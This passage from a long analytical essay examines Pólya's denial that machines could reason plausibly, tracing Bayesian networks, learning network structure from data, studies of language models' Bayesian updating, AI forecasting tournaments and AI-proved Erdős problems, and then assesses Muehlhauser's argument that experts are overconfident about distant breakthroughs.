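Software made the method available to people who had no interest in the algorithms. Danish researchers who had built a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders founded a company, Hugin, to sell a program based on junction trees. Spiegelhalter's group in Cambridge developed BUGS, which let statisticians describe a network and leave the sampling to the computer. Heckerman and Horvitz moved to Microsoft, where their group built networks that helped people find out why a printer wasn't working. By March 1995, there were enough practical applications to fill a special section of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing.

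Researchers also discovered that several fields had been using Bayesian networks under other names. The Kalman filter, which engineers had used since the 1960s to track aircraft and spacecraft, is message passing along a chain. So is the standard algorithm for hidden Markov models, on which speech recognition then depended. Networks whose probability tables came from data rather than from experts soon became common.

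In March 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery announced that Pearl had won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for developing "a calculus for probabilistic and causal reasoning". The probabilistic part was largely complete by 1988. Most of the causal part came later, and it distinguishes observing an event from causing it, which Bayes' theorem alone does not do. If you see that a sprinkler is on, you can infer that the season is probably dry, but you learn nothing about the season if you turn the sprinkler on yourself. To represent turning it on, Pearl's calculus deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler before computing any probabilities.

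## How much of the prediction has been overturned

The diagnosis programs computed posteriors from models that people supplied, and nobody now disputes that a machine can do this. But the background knowledge in Pathfinder about which findings go together came from Bharat Nathwani, who had told its builders. Pólya's denial is harder to refute when the machine has to find the model itself, or when nobody has turned the question into variables and tables.

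### Learning the arrows from data

Once a network has its arrows, a program can fill in the probability tables by counting past cases, but finding the arrows is harder. Gregory Cooper and Edward Herskovits published the method that most later work builds on in *A Bayesian Method for the Induction of Probabilistic Networks from Data* (1992). They treated each possible arrangement of arrows as a hypothesis and the past cases as evidence, then scored each arrangement using Bayes' theorem.

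A graph's score can be computed by going through the patients in turn, predicting each value from the patients already seen, and multiplying together the probabilities that these predictions gave to the actual values. For a yes-or-no variable, each prediction follows Carnap's rule, (s + 1)/(n + 2), with separate counts for each row of the variable's table. If all graphs start out equally probable, the graph with the highest score is the most probable given the data.

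Suppose a hospital has records of 20 patients, ten with a fever and ten without. Eight of the ten with a fever had chills, as did two of the ten without. If the graph has no arrow between fever and chills, the program counts all 20 patients together and gives the recorded chills a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million. If an arrow runs from fever to chills, the program counts the two groups separately, and the probability is about 1 in 245,000. The recorded chills are therefore about 16 times as probable with the arrow as without it.

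If the chills had been split six and four, the records would have supported leaving the arrow out, by about 1.4 to 1. An extra arrow divides the patients into smaller groups, and the program makes some poor early predictions because it has to learn about each group from scratch. The arrow is worth including only if it improves later predictions enough to make up for those. I. J. Good wanted a machine that favours simple hypotheses but knew of no adequate measure of simplicity, and the score provides one, at least for networks.

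A program can't score every possible graph when there are many variables. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10^18. Cooper and Herskovits wrote a search program, K2, that needs a person to first list the variables with possible causes before their effects. K2 starts each variable with no parents, keeps adding whichever earlier variable raises the score most, and stops when no addition helps. They tested it on 10,000 simulated patients from ALARM, an existing network with 37 variables and 46 arrows for monitoring people under anaesthesia. K2 recovered the network except for one missing arrow and one extra.

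The conditions favored K2 because the records were complete, they came from exactly the type of network it searches for, and the researchers supplied a correct order for the variables. The order matters because, in the fever example, an arrow from chills to fever gets exactly the same score as one from fever to chills. Later methods search without a fixed order, but they often can't determine the direction of some arrows from records alone. People also still choose which variables to record, how finely to divide them, and whether to allow for an unrecorded common cause.

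A machine can learn which evidence bears on which conclusion, and how strongly. This is a good part of what Pólya meant by background. But the machine learns within a framework that people have built, and a historian with a box of documents has no such framework.

### Whether language models update correctly

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text from a large share of everything people have published. It therefore has background knowledge that nobody had to list, and people can question it in ordinary language. This doesn't show whether it revises probabilities correctly given new evidence, which researchers can measure directly only where they know the right answer.

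In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Linlu Qiu, Fei Sha and colleagues tested how well language models infer a person's preferences. An assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, learns which flight the traveller wanted, and tries again with three new ones, for five rounds. The traveller has one of 624 possible sets of preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, few enough for an ordinary program to keep a probability for each set and apply Bayes' theorem exactly. After five rounds, this program chose the right flight about 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Language models did much worse, and most hardly improved after the first round.

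The researchers then trained language models to imitate the Bayesian program, including its early mistakes, and this worked better than training them on the correct answers. In the first round nobody can know what the traveller likes, so training on the correct answer teaches the model to pick a flight that the evidence does not yet support. The Bayesian program's guess is what a sensible assistant would conclude at that point. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and at a shopping task that their training had not included. They learned by imitation and practice, which is how Pólya said people learn plausible reasoning.

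*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), by Ritwik Gupta and colleagues, distinguishes starting with a poor prior from updating badly on evidence. They showed language models a series of flips of a possibly biased coin and asked for the next one. The models started with poor priors but then updated roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. With enough flips, a poor prior does little harm. Suppose the coin is fair, but a model starts as if it had already seen seven heads in ten flips. After 100 real flips with 50 heads, its probability of heads is 57/110, or 52%. After only two flips with one head, it is still 8/12, or 67%. For most open questions, the available evidence is closer to two flips than to a hundred, so the prior matters a great deal.

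Language models have another fault that MYCIN's designers would recognize. The order of a series of coin flips shouldn't affect a model's prediction, but Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes found in 2024 that it does. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that the predictions come close to what Bayes' theorem requires when averaged over many orderings, but the prediction for any one ordering may not.

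### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are a better test of open questions because they concern real events and nobody supplies a table of likelihoods. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Some of its questions come from regularly published data, such as share prices. Others come from prediction markets and similar sites, and often concern one-off events.

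In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model weigh the reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

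The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so this result relies on a statistical estimate of how they would do on newer questions. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the comparison is with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but its objection seems fair.

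The other complaint comes from a pseudonymous forum post. On market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated that, of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, none had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. The superforecasters hadn't beaten it either. A system that copied the price would have looked excellent, so the rankings on these questions are weak evidence of whether a machine can judge a one-off event without help from the crowd.

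A tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus from January to April 2026 avoids both problems. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' questions over the same period, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus (2026) combined the professionals into one team and the best ten bots into another. On its scale, where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

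People kept a clearer lead individually, with nine of the ten professionals finishing above every bot, though the differences at the top were small enough to be luck. This comparison, the best controlled of them, suggests that by early 2026 a group of AI systems was about as good as a group of professionals and that single systems were slightly behind.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In the previous Cup, people took the top two places and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so a single win could easily be luck, but the run of high places is harder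 to put down to luck.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, bears on Pólya's point about background. It grants that language models lack the feel for how things usually go that people get from living, but its author now thinks this feel matters less than he once believed. People often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take too long, whereas Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Metaculus Cup question and monitored the Vatican's newsletters for another. He adds that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability, rely too heavily on their own reasoning, and miss connections that other forecasters make.

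People still write the questions and the rules for settling them. The standard instructions for Metaculus's own bots also include the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, which is background in Pólya's sense. But none of those bots finished in the top ten, and they still had to decide for themselves what the news implied. That task is far closer to working from the historian's box of documents than working from a list of diseases and findings is.

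### Guessing and proving in mathematics

Pólya thought mathematics was in several respects the best material for studying inductive reasoning, because its subjects are simple and clear. He wanted readers to notice how their confidence in a conjecture changed as evidence came in. A machine that did well on open mathematical problems would therefore be succeeding in the subject he chose for studying this kind of reasoning.

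Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved his conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than those based on a square grid, which most mathematicians had believed to be essentially the best possible. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

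Announcements like this don't show how many problems a model failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed its list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of papers. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

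GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, settled two of the 68. The other four models settled none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra settled three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
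| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts, covering most of the remaining problems, all failed. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at more than $220,000 and calls AI breakthroughs of this kind "real but still fairly uncommon". The Lean requirement may hide some of AI's ability. The unit-distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

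Both disproofs went against the expectations of the people who posed the problems. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different groups have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that, in a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In the best earlier construction, the largest number was about 22% of 2^n. Astra proved that large enough sets can get below any fixed fraction.

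In Problem 74, points are joined by links, and linked points must have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that an infinite network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it was extremely close to needing only two. Astra proved that three colours are enough if the finite parts are close enough to needing only two. The task did not tell Astra whether either conjecture was true, and it had to work on a disproof that the posers would have thought unlikely to exist.

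The number of solutions rose quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, credits many of these solutions to OpenAI's release.

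Far more results have been claimed than independently checked. Epoch AI ran Astra's five solutions through a checker designed to resist cheating, so they are about as certain as mathematical results can be, provided that the Lean statements express the conjectures correctly. Bloom reviewed the statements that an AI system had translated into Lean. Many of the October results also have Lean proofs. But Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays a Retraction Watch report that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results.

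Errors appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a wrong sign and revised 14 others. Other papers are hard to check because they are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those supposedly solved. The colleague thought the paper so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

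The originality of some of the results is also in doubt. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This is a serious complaint about credit, but a much weaker defence of Pólya, because he taught mathematicians to follow analogies and adapt known methods, and counted that as plausible reasoning.

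### What would count as refuting Pólya

A defender of Pólya could accept all of these results and still deny that any machine has drawn a plausible inference in his sense. A proof is demonstrative reasoning, which he had already conceded that machines could do. He cared about telling a more reasonable guess from a less reasonable one, and a program without that ability could still find a proof by guessing until one passed, because Lean rejects every wrong proof. A forecast is a number, and he thought numbers were the wrong form for judgments of plausibility.

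Astra could not have solved these problems by blind search. If a proof takes 100 steps and each step offers only ten options, there are 10^100 routes, too many to search blindly on any budget. Yet Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, for at most $271 each time, using three distinct arguments in Adamczewski and Bloom's judgment. Some part of the system must be steering it towards promising lines of argument. The evidence of steering is weaker for problems 548 and 571, which Astra solved once in three tries, but a blind search would have found nothing there either.

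The objection is stronger when it concerns the choice of questions. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them, and that Erdős was famous for both. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Lemmas are intermediate results used to prove a theorem, so a model that proves a hard theorem has to find some and can't be entirely without this skill. Choosing a problem that other people will want to work on for fifty years is a different skill, and none of these results tests it.

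Pólya wrote that a machine has no background, but he did not say what a machine would have to do to show that it had one. If no performance could ever count, his sentence is a claim about what happens inside a reasoner, perhaps about what it is like to find a conjecture convincing, rather than a prediction about what people can build. Neither a tournament nor a proof checker could settle such a claim. Muehlhauser could not then list it as a failed prediction, nor could Pólya's defenders use it to forecast anything.

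If "never" was a prediction about performance, it now looks wrong even for open questions, as long as people pose them. The quality of the machines' judgment is less clear, because tests so far mostly measure final answers. Pólya's patterns describe how a belief should change in response to new evidence. Conditional forecasts, such as how much more likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election, come close to measuring this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions around late 2025, and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there still expected the best people to be ahead a year later, and a proper benchmark was under way.

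Mathematics would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could ask AI systems and specialists in each field how likely each conjecture on a new list of open conjectures is to be true. They could then provide partial evidence, such as a proof of a special case or the failure of a similar conjecture, and ask again. Without a proof checker, the systems couldn't keep searching until an answer passed. The researchers would score the answers when somebody settled a conjecture. A person who had given 90% to problem 1 would have done badly, and it would be interesting to know what Astra would have given. To test the choice of questions as well, the systems could propose their own conjectures, and mathematicians could rate them alongside human ones without knowing which were which, as Yu's experts did with MYCIN's prescriptions.

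If the systems did no better than repeating the opinion of whoever posed the problem, Pólya's defenders would have a strong case that solving problems and judging plausibility are different abilities. If the systems matched the specialists, and changed their confidence by sensible amounts as the evidence came in, little would seem to remain of the denial as a claim about what machines can do. The first conjectures to be settled will tend to be those that are easy for AI systems, which would make the systems look better than they are. The organisers would need to wait for the slower ones, or include some that mathematicians had already settled in unpublished work.

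## The view that experts underestimate unforeseen breakthroughs

Pólya's "never" now looks wrong as a prediction about performance. In *Overconfident Pessimism*, Muehlhauser also claims that Pólya should not have been so sure in 1954, and that scientists still make the same mistake about other technologies.

The argument starts from how hard it is to predict new ideas. Pólya could not have said when computers would reason with probabilities, nor could Rutherford have said when atoms would supply power. If nobody can tell when an idea will come, nobody can be confident that it will come soon or that it won't. Yet the computer scientists Muehlhauser talked to agreed that the future is very hard to predict, and then told him confidently that some difficult technology was more than 50 years away.

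He doesn't name them, but a 2013 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) gives a public example. In 2009 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at MIT, said he saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build computers smarter than themselves. But he thought "a few thousand years" was a more reasonable estimate than the ten to a hundred years that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had suggested.

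### What "more than 50 years" implies

Muehlhauser doesn't put a number on the scientists' confidence. Suppose it is 95%, and that the chance of a breakthrough, p, is the same every year. The technology then has to fail to appear 50 times in a row:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.95

This gives a p of about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 each year. Other levels of confidence imply other annual chances:

| Confidence that it is more than 50 years away | Implied chance each year | Years until it is as likely as not |
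|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 73 | 50 |
| 80% | 1 in 225 | 155 |
| 95% | 1 in 975 | 676 |
| 99% | 1 in 4,975 | 3,448 |

A scientist who is 95% sure that a breakthrough won't come within 50 years is therefore saying that it probably won't come for centuries, which is a much bolder claim than "50 years" suggests. The annual chance doesn't have to be constant and might be negligible for 40 years before rising, but the total over 50 years is still only 5%, and the scientist needs a reason to think that a breakthrough is so unlikely in the first 40 years.

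Someone who knows almost nothing else about AI can still treat its record of failure as some evidence. By 2012 AI researchers had been trying for 56 years, counting from the workshop that gave the field its name. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, the same (s + 1)/(n + 2) that Carnap's measure gives, then puts the probability that another 50 years will pass without success at 57/107, or 53%. That probability would reach 95% only after about 950 years of failure. The rule is optimistic, since it gives a brand-new project an even chance of success in its first year. Someone might instead know only that the wait is between 10 and 10,000 years. Spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 years are equally likely, gives a 77% probability that the wait is more than 50 years.

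Muehlhauser rightly says that people who know little should widen their range of dates in both directions. But a technology can't arrive before today, and there is no limit to how late it can arrive, so a very wide range can put most of the probability on distant dates. Ignorance can therefore justify "probably more than 50 years", but it can't easily justify 95% confidence in that claim.

MIRI proposed that nobody should be 70% confident either that AI will come within 30 years or that it will take more than 100. A person could respect both limits and still be 80% sure that AI is more than 50 years away.

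### Insight and grind

Muehlhauser limits his argument to technologies that depend on new ideas. He draws on *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which distinguishes insight from grind. Grind is a lot of work and money applied to a problem people broadly know how to solve. Making a video game takes creative work, but studios have made many games, and their release dates are rarely wildly wrong. Insight is a new and unexpected idea. Riemann published his conjecture about prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove it.

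Grind is easier to predict because it has many steps, so lucky breaks and delays tend to cancel out. Three hypothetical projects each take 100 years on average. People have to complete the steps in order, and each step has a constant chance of being finished at any time.

| Number of steps | Average time per step | Chance of finishing within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 39% |
| 5 | 20 years | 11% |
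| 50 | 2 years | less than 1 in 100,000 |

Forecasters have an excellent reason to say "more than 50 years" if they know that 50 steps remain and that nobody can skip any, but not if they are waiting for a single idea, even though the average wait is the same. Armstrong and Sotala point out that nobody knows what insights are missing for AI. With Riemann's conjecture, at least the statement to prove is clear. There may also be several separate routes to AI. If two independent routes each had five steps, the chance that at least one would succeed within 50 years would be 21%, compared with 11% for a single route.

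The distinction also counts against some optimists. Many have predicted that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power. This assumes that AI requires only grind, so they would have to show that it needs no new ideas.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predict similar dates for AI, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently mistaken a column about how people reached their predictions for one about who was an expert. They accepted the correction. The distinction between insight and grind doesn't depend on that data.

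Muehlhauser's main example may fit this view only in part. Pólya could hardly have foreseen Pearl's insight of passing messages through a network. But the Leeds diagnosis program needed only an eighteenth-century theorem, a computer and the records of 600 patients. If Pólya meant to deny that a machine could do what that program did, the unpredictability of new ideas doesn't excuse his error.

### Why experts might be too sure

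Muehlhauser thinks Wilbur Wright was concentrating on the difficulties of flight, saw no way past them, and mistook his own lack of a solution for evidence that one was far away. He doesn't think Wright wanted flight to be far off.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had described this mistake 30 years earlier in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), where he separates "impossible" from "hard to imagine" and remarks that "the first is about it; the second is about you". In 1964 his student T. G. Evans finished a program that reasoned by analogy about geometric figures. According to Minsky, skeptics had assumed that no machine could do this because they couldn't explain how a person does it. When the program worked, some of them seemed to argue that this sort of reasoning couldn't be so important after all. Minsky thought expertise could even make the mistake more likely,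 because specialists who are used to explaining that a computer contains only small electric currents find it hard to believe that there is room for a mind.

Minsky was himself too pessimistic in agreeing with the skeptics that nobody can build a machine to do what nobody can explain. He objected only to their assumption that no explanation would ever come. Language models have now learned from examples to do many things that nobody can explain step by step.

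Four years before Pólya's book, Turing gave a different explanation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He discussed people who grant that machines can do various things but insist, usually without support, that nobody will ever make one do X, where X might be learning from experience or enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useless for any job slightly different from the one they were built for. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

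Turing thought many of those limits came from a lack of storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare. Pólya's remark that a machine has no background was a fair description of such machines, because they could store so little. But storage was growing fast. Turing guessed that a machine with a billion binary digits of storage could pass for a person in typed conversation. That was about half of what he thought the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained.

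Turing also discusses a more careful way to describe a machine's limits. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything. Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that this didn't rule out a machine that could, and meant only that Lovelace had no evidence that the Engine would. Pólya could correctly have made the same limited claim about the computers of 1954.

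In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke named two kinds of failed pessimism. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead. A failure of imagination happens when the forecaster doesn't allow for crucial facts that are still undiscovered. Pólya's kind of failure depends on what he meant. Good's 1950 book already contained the theory for a machine that weighs evidence using numbers people supply, so denying that such a machine was possible would be a failure of nerve. Foreseeing a machine that gets its background knowledge by reading much of what people have written would have taken a great deal of imagination.

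Social pressure may also matter, because scientists learn to distrust bold claims. "AI will arrive soon" sounds bold, while "AI won't arrive soon" sounds like healthy doubt even when it is said with the same confidence. Muehlhauser thinks this is due to the wording, since the second claim sounds much less modest as "everybody who works on this for the next 50 years will fail". One of his readers added that scientists lose little prestige if they wrongly rule out a breakthrough, but look like mere enthusiasts if they wrongly predict one.

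Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) develops several of these ideas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is 50 years away or two. People said flight was decades away when it was, and kept saying so until shortly before it happened. An expert who can't see how to do something is about as likely to say "50 years" whether it is near or far off, so by Bayes' theorem, hearing this should hardly change your estimate of when it will happen.

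Yudkowsky also argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know most, while most experts have only average knowledge. Pólya, for example, had no way to know how the British codebreakers had scored evidence. Experts also tend to judge difficulty by the tools they have. In an informal Twitter poll, Yudkowsky asked how old a neural network result had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week. The most common answer was five years.

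He also doubts that most experts who call AGI distant are using any model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One of their examples was scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best programs at the time scored 50 to 60%. Within months, a new method reached about 70%.

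Yudkowsky takes the silence as a sign that the panel hadn't thought through its longer forecast. That seems plausible, but the researchers became more careful when he asked for a specific claim with a deadline, and the Winograd prediction was correct. Programs did not reach 90% until 2019, after the two years were up.

He has better evidence in a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and together they gave it an even chance within 44 years. Others were asked almost the same question about every *occupation*, and together they gave it an even chance within 121 years. A commenter points out that the second group had first given dates for a series of individual jobs, which may have pushed their final date back. Even so, a forecast that moves by 77 years because of how the question is asked can't rest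 on much knowledge.

### Flight and atomic power

Muehlhauser's two companion cases are weaker than they look. The only evidence for Wright's remark about flight is a 1908 speech in which he recalled making it to his brother seven years earlier, and by then it made a good story. He also kept working on the problem after 1901, which suggests he wasn't very sure it was hopeless.

Even if Wright remembered correctly, his forecast may have been reasonable. Someone who gives flight an even chance of arriving within 50 years, with the same chance every year, also gives it a 2.7% chance of arriving within two. If 40 inventions all looked that far away, about one should arrive within two years. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay makes the same point with a 20-sided die. If you roll until you get a 1, you should expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds.

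Yudkowsky's extra example has the same weakness. By his account, Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one himself. But predictions made with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence that Fermi was overconfident.

Rutherford was much more confident when he dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before Fermi's reactor ran. Muehlhauser puts the gap at 18 years, which is defensible only if Rutherford meant usable power.

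Rutherford did have a reason for his claim. Physicists at the time split atoms by firing particles at them, which used far more energy than it released. He was right about that method but wrong to rule out every other, including one that depended on nuclear fission, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938.

### Ignorance and models of the obstacle

Muehlhauser's argument shows that it is inconsistent to claim to know little about future technology and also to be sure that some technology is at least 50 years away. The argument doesn't apply to someone who understands what stands in the technology's way. His readers offered examples of justified pessimism. Nobody will build a perpetual motion machine or square the circle with a ruler and compass. We can also be confident that travel near the speed of light is far off, because engineers know roughly what every practical form of propulsion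 can do, and none comes close.

Muehlhauser agreed, and suggested that a forecaster can be more confident when using a model whose parts can each be checked against data. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) reach a similar view in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, where they say case studies illustrate that models are superior to expert judgement.

Rutherford's case shows that a model supports a prediction of "never" only if it covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion because it applies to every possible machine, but Rutherford's reasoning applied only to bombardment. Pólya's point about background was a good objection to a machine that knows only what an operator types in, but a much weaker one to a machine that learns.

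Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could have a good enough model of AI. To know that it is decades away, you would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find, and people usually learn that only when they have nearly finished. As a general rule, this goes too far. One of Muehlhauser's readers gives the example of the Lindelöf hypothesis, which is unproved and would follow from any proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Since mathematicians can't yet prove even this weaker statement, they have some reason to think that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't close, without knowing what it would look like.

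That reasoning works because logic guarantees which statement is easier. Even a great expert's hunch about difficulty is much less reliable. MIRI recounts a lecture from the early 1920s in which the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly predicted that everyone present would live to see a proof of Riemann's conjecture, some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and none would see a proof about a certain irrational power. The proof about the irrational power came within a few years, Fermat's last theorem was not proved until 1994, and Riemann's conjecture is still open.

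The original version of Muehlhauser's essay accused the scientists he had talked to of overconfidence. A reader asked how he could know that without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. He accepted the objection and revised the essay to say only that they *might* be overconfident, depending on how their other predictions turned out. Some pessimists have been right, including the AI researchers surveyed in 1973, whose most common answer was that human-level AI was more than 50 years away. Muehlhauser's three famous failures can't show whether experts are generally overconfident, since he chose them because they failed.

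He still maintains that the scientists contradicted themselves. That depends on how sure they were. If "hard to predict" meant a very wide range of dates, and "more than 50 years" meant a 75% probability, the two statements are consistent. If they were 95% sure and had no model of the obstacle, he is right. His essay doesn't give enough detail to tell.

### Muehlhauser's remedies

Muehlhauser's first remedy is to "consider the opposite", which means asking yourself why your judgment might be wrong. He cites evidence that when people estimate a quantity by giving a range they are 80% sure contains the right answer, it does so only 30 to 40% of the time. In a 2004 study, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman had people estimate the low end and the high end in separate stages, so that they had to think of reasons for each. Their ranges then contained the answer nearly 60% of the time, which is still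 well short of 80%.

The method is harder to use on breakthroughs, because the most important reason you might be wrong is an idea that nobody has had yet. One reader suggested imagining that it is 20 years from now, that the technology exists, and that you have to explain how it happened. This might have helped Pólya if he had imagined a machine that learned through imitation and practice, as his students did. But another reader said that such exercises had never given him a new idea. They could even increase the overconfidence they are meant to prevent, because someone who looks hard for a route and finds none may become surer that none exists.

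The second remedy is calibration training. You write down a probability for each prediction, check what happened, and adjust. If you are well calibrated, about 60% of the things you give a 60% chance will happen. Weather forecasters are good at this, and Muehlhauser attributes their skill to quick and regular feedback. Armstrong and Sotala list feedback among the conditions for good expert judgment, but forecasts about human-level AI provide almost none.

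Muehlhauser expects practice with short-term forecasts to improve long-term ones, because most people are too confident about nearly everything and training makes them less so. When a reader challenged this, Muehlhauser replied that several studies had found that training in one subject improved calibration in another, but he knew of none that tested whether short-term practice improved long-term forecasts. Another reader noticed that users of PredictionBook, a website for recording predictions, were well calibrated on average except when they said 0% or 100%. If that is typical, people who say something will "never" happen are probably overconfident, since "never" means 0%.

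The most useful part of his advice may be to record many negative predictions, because a forecaster can then learn something from them without waiting 50 years. Suppose she lists 100 unrelated technologies and is 95% sure that each is more than 50 years away. If each technology's annual chance of arriving is constant, she should expect about one to arrive in the first ten years. If five arrived, she would have good reason to think she had been too pessimistic, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see five or more less than 1% of the time.

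Muehlhauser also recommends that people read lists of failed negative predictions. Doing so may shake the confidence of someone who has never doubted a negative prediction, but it is poor training in calibration, because the lists leave out the predictions that came true.

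## The view that failed pessimism proves little

Muehlhauser conceded that he couldn't call the scientists overconfident without counting their correct denials. A critic could go further and argue that a list of failed denials is almost no evidence of overconfidence, no matter how long the list is or how famous the people on it are.

### How a list misleads

Suppose experts make 100 predictions such as "nobody will build this within 50 years", and are 90% sure of each. If 90 prove right and ten prove wrong, the experts are perfectly calibrated. But few people write about a machine that still doesn't exist, so a list of past predictions includes only the ten failures, and its readers see only experts who were wrong. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by choosing examples by their outcome.

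If 40 of the 100 denials had failed, the experts would be badly overconfident, yet a list of their ten most striking failures would look much the same. In Turing's units, the list provides about 0 decibans of evidence of overconfidence, because it is almost as easy to compile when experts are well calibrated. A random sample is far more informative. If four of ten denials drawn at random from a large collection had failed, that result would favour a true failure rate of 40% over one of 10% by about 22 to 1, since its probability is about 25% at the higher rate and about 1% at the lower.

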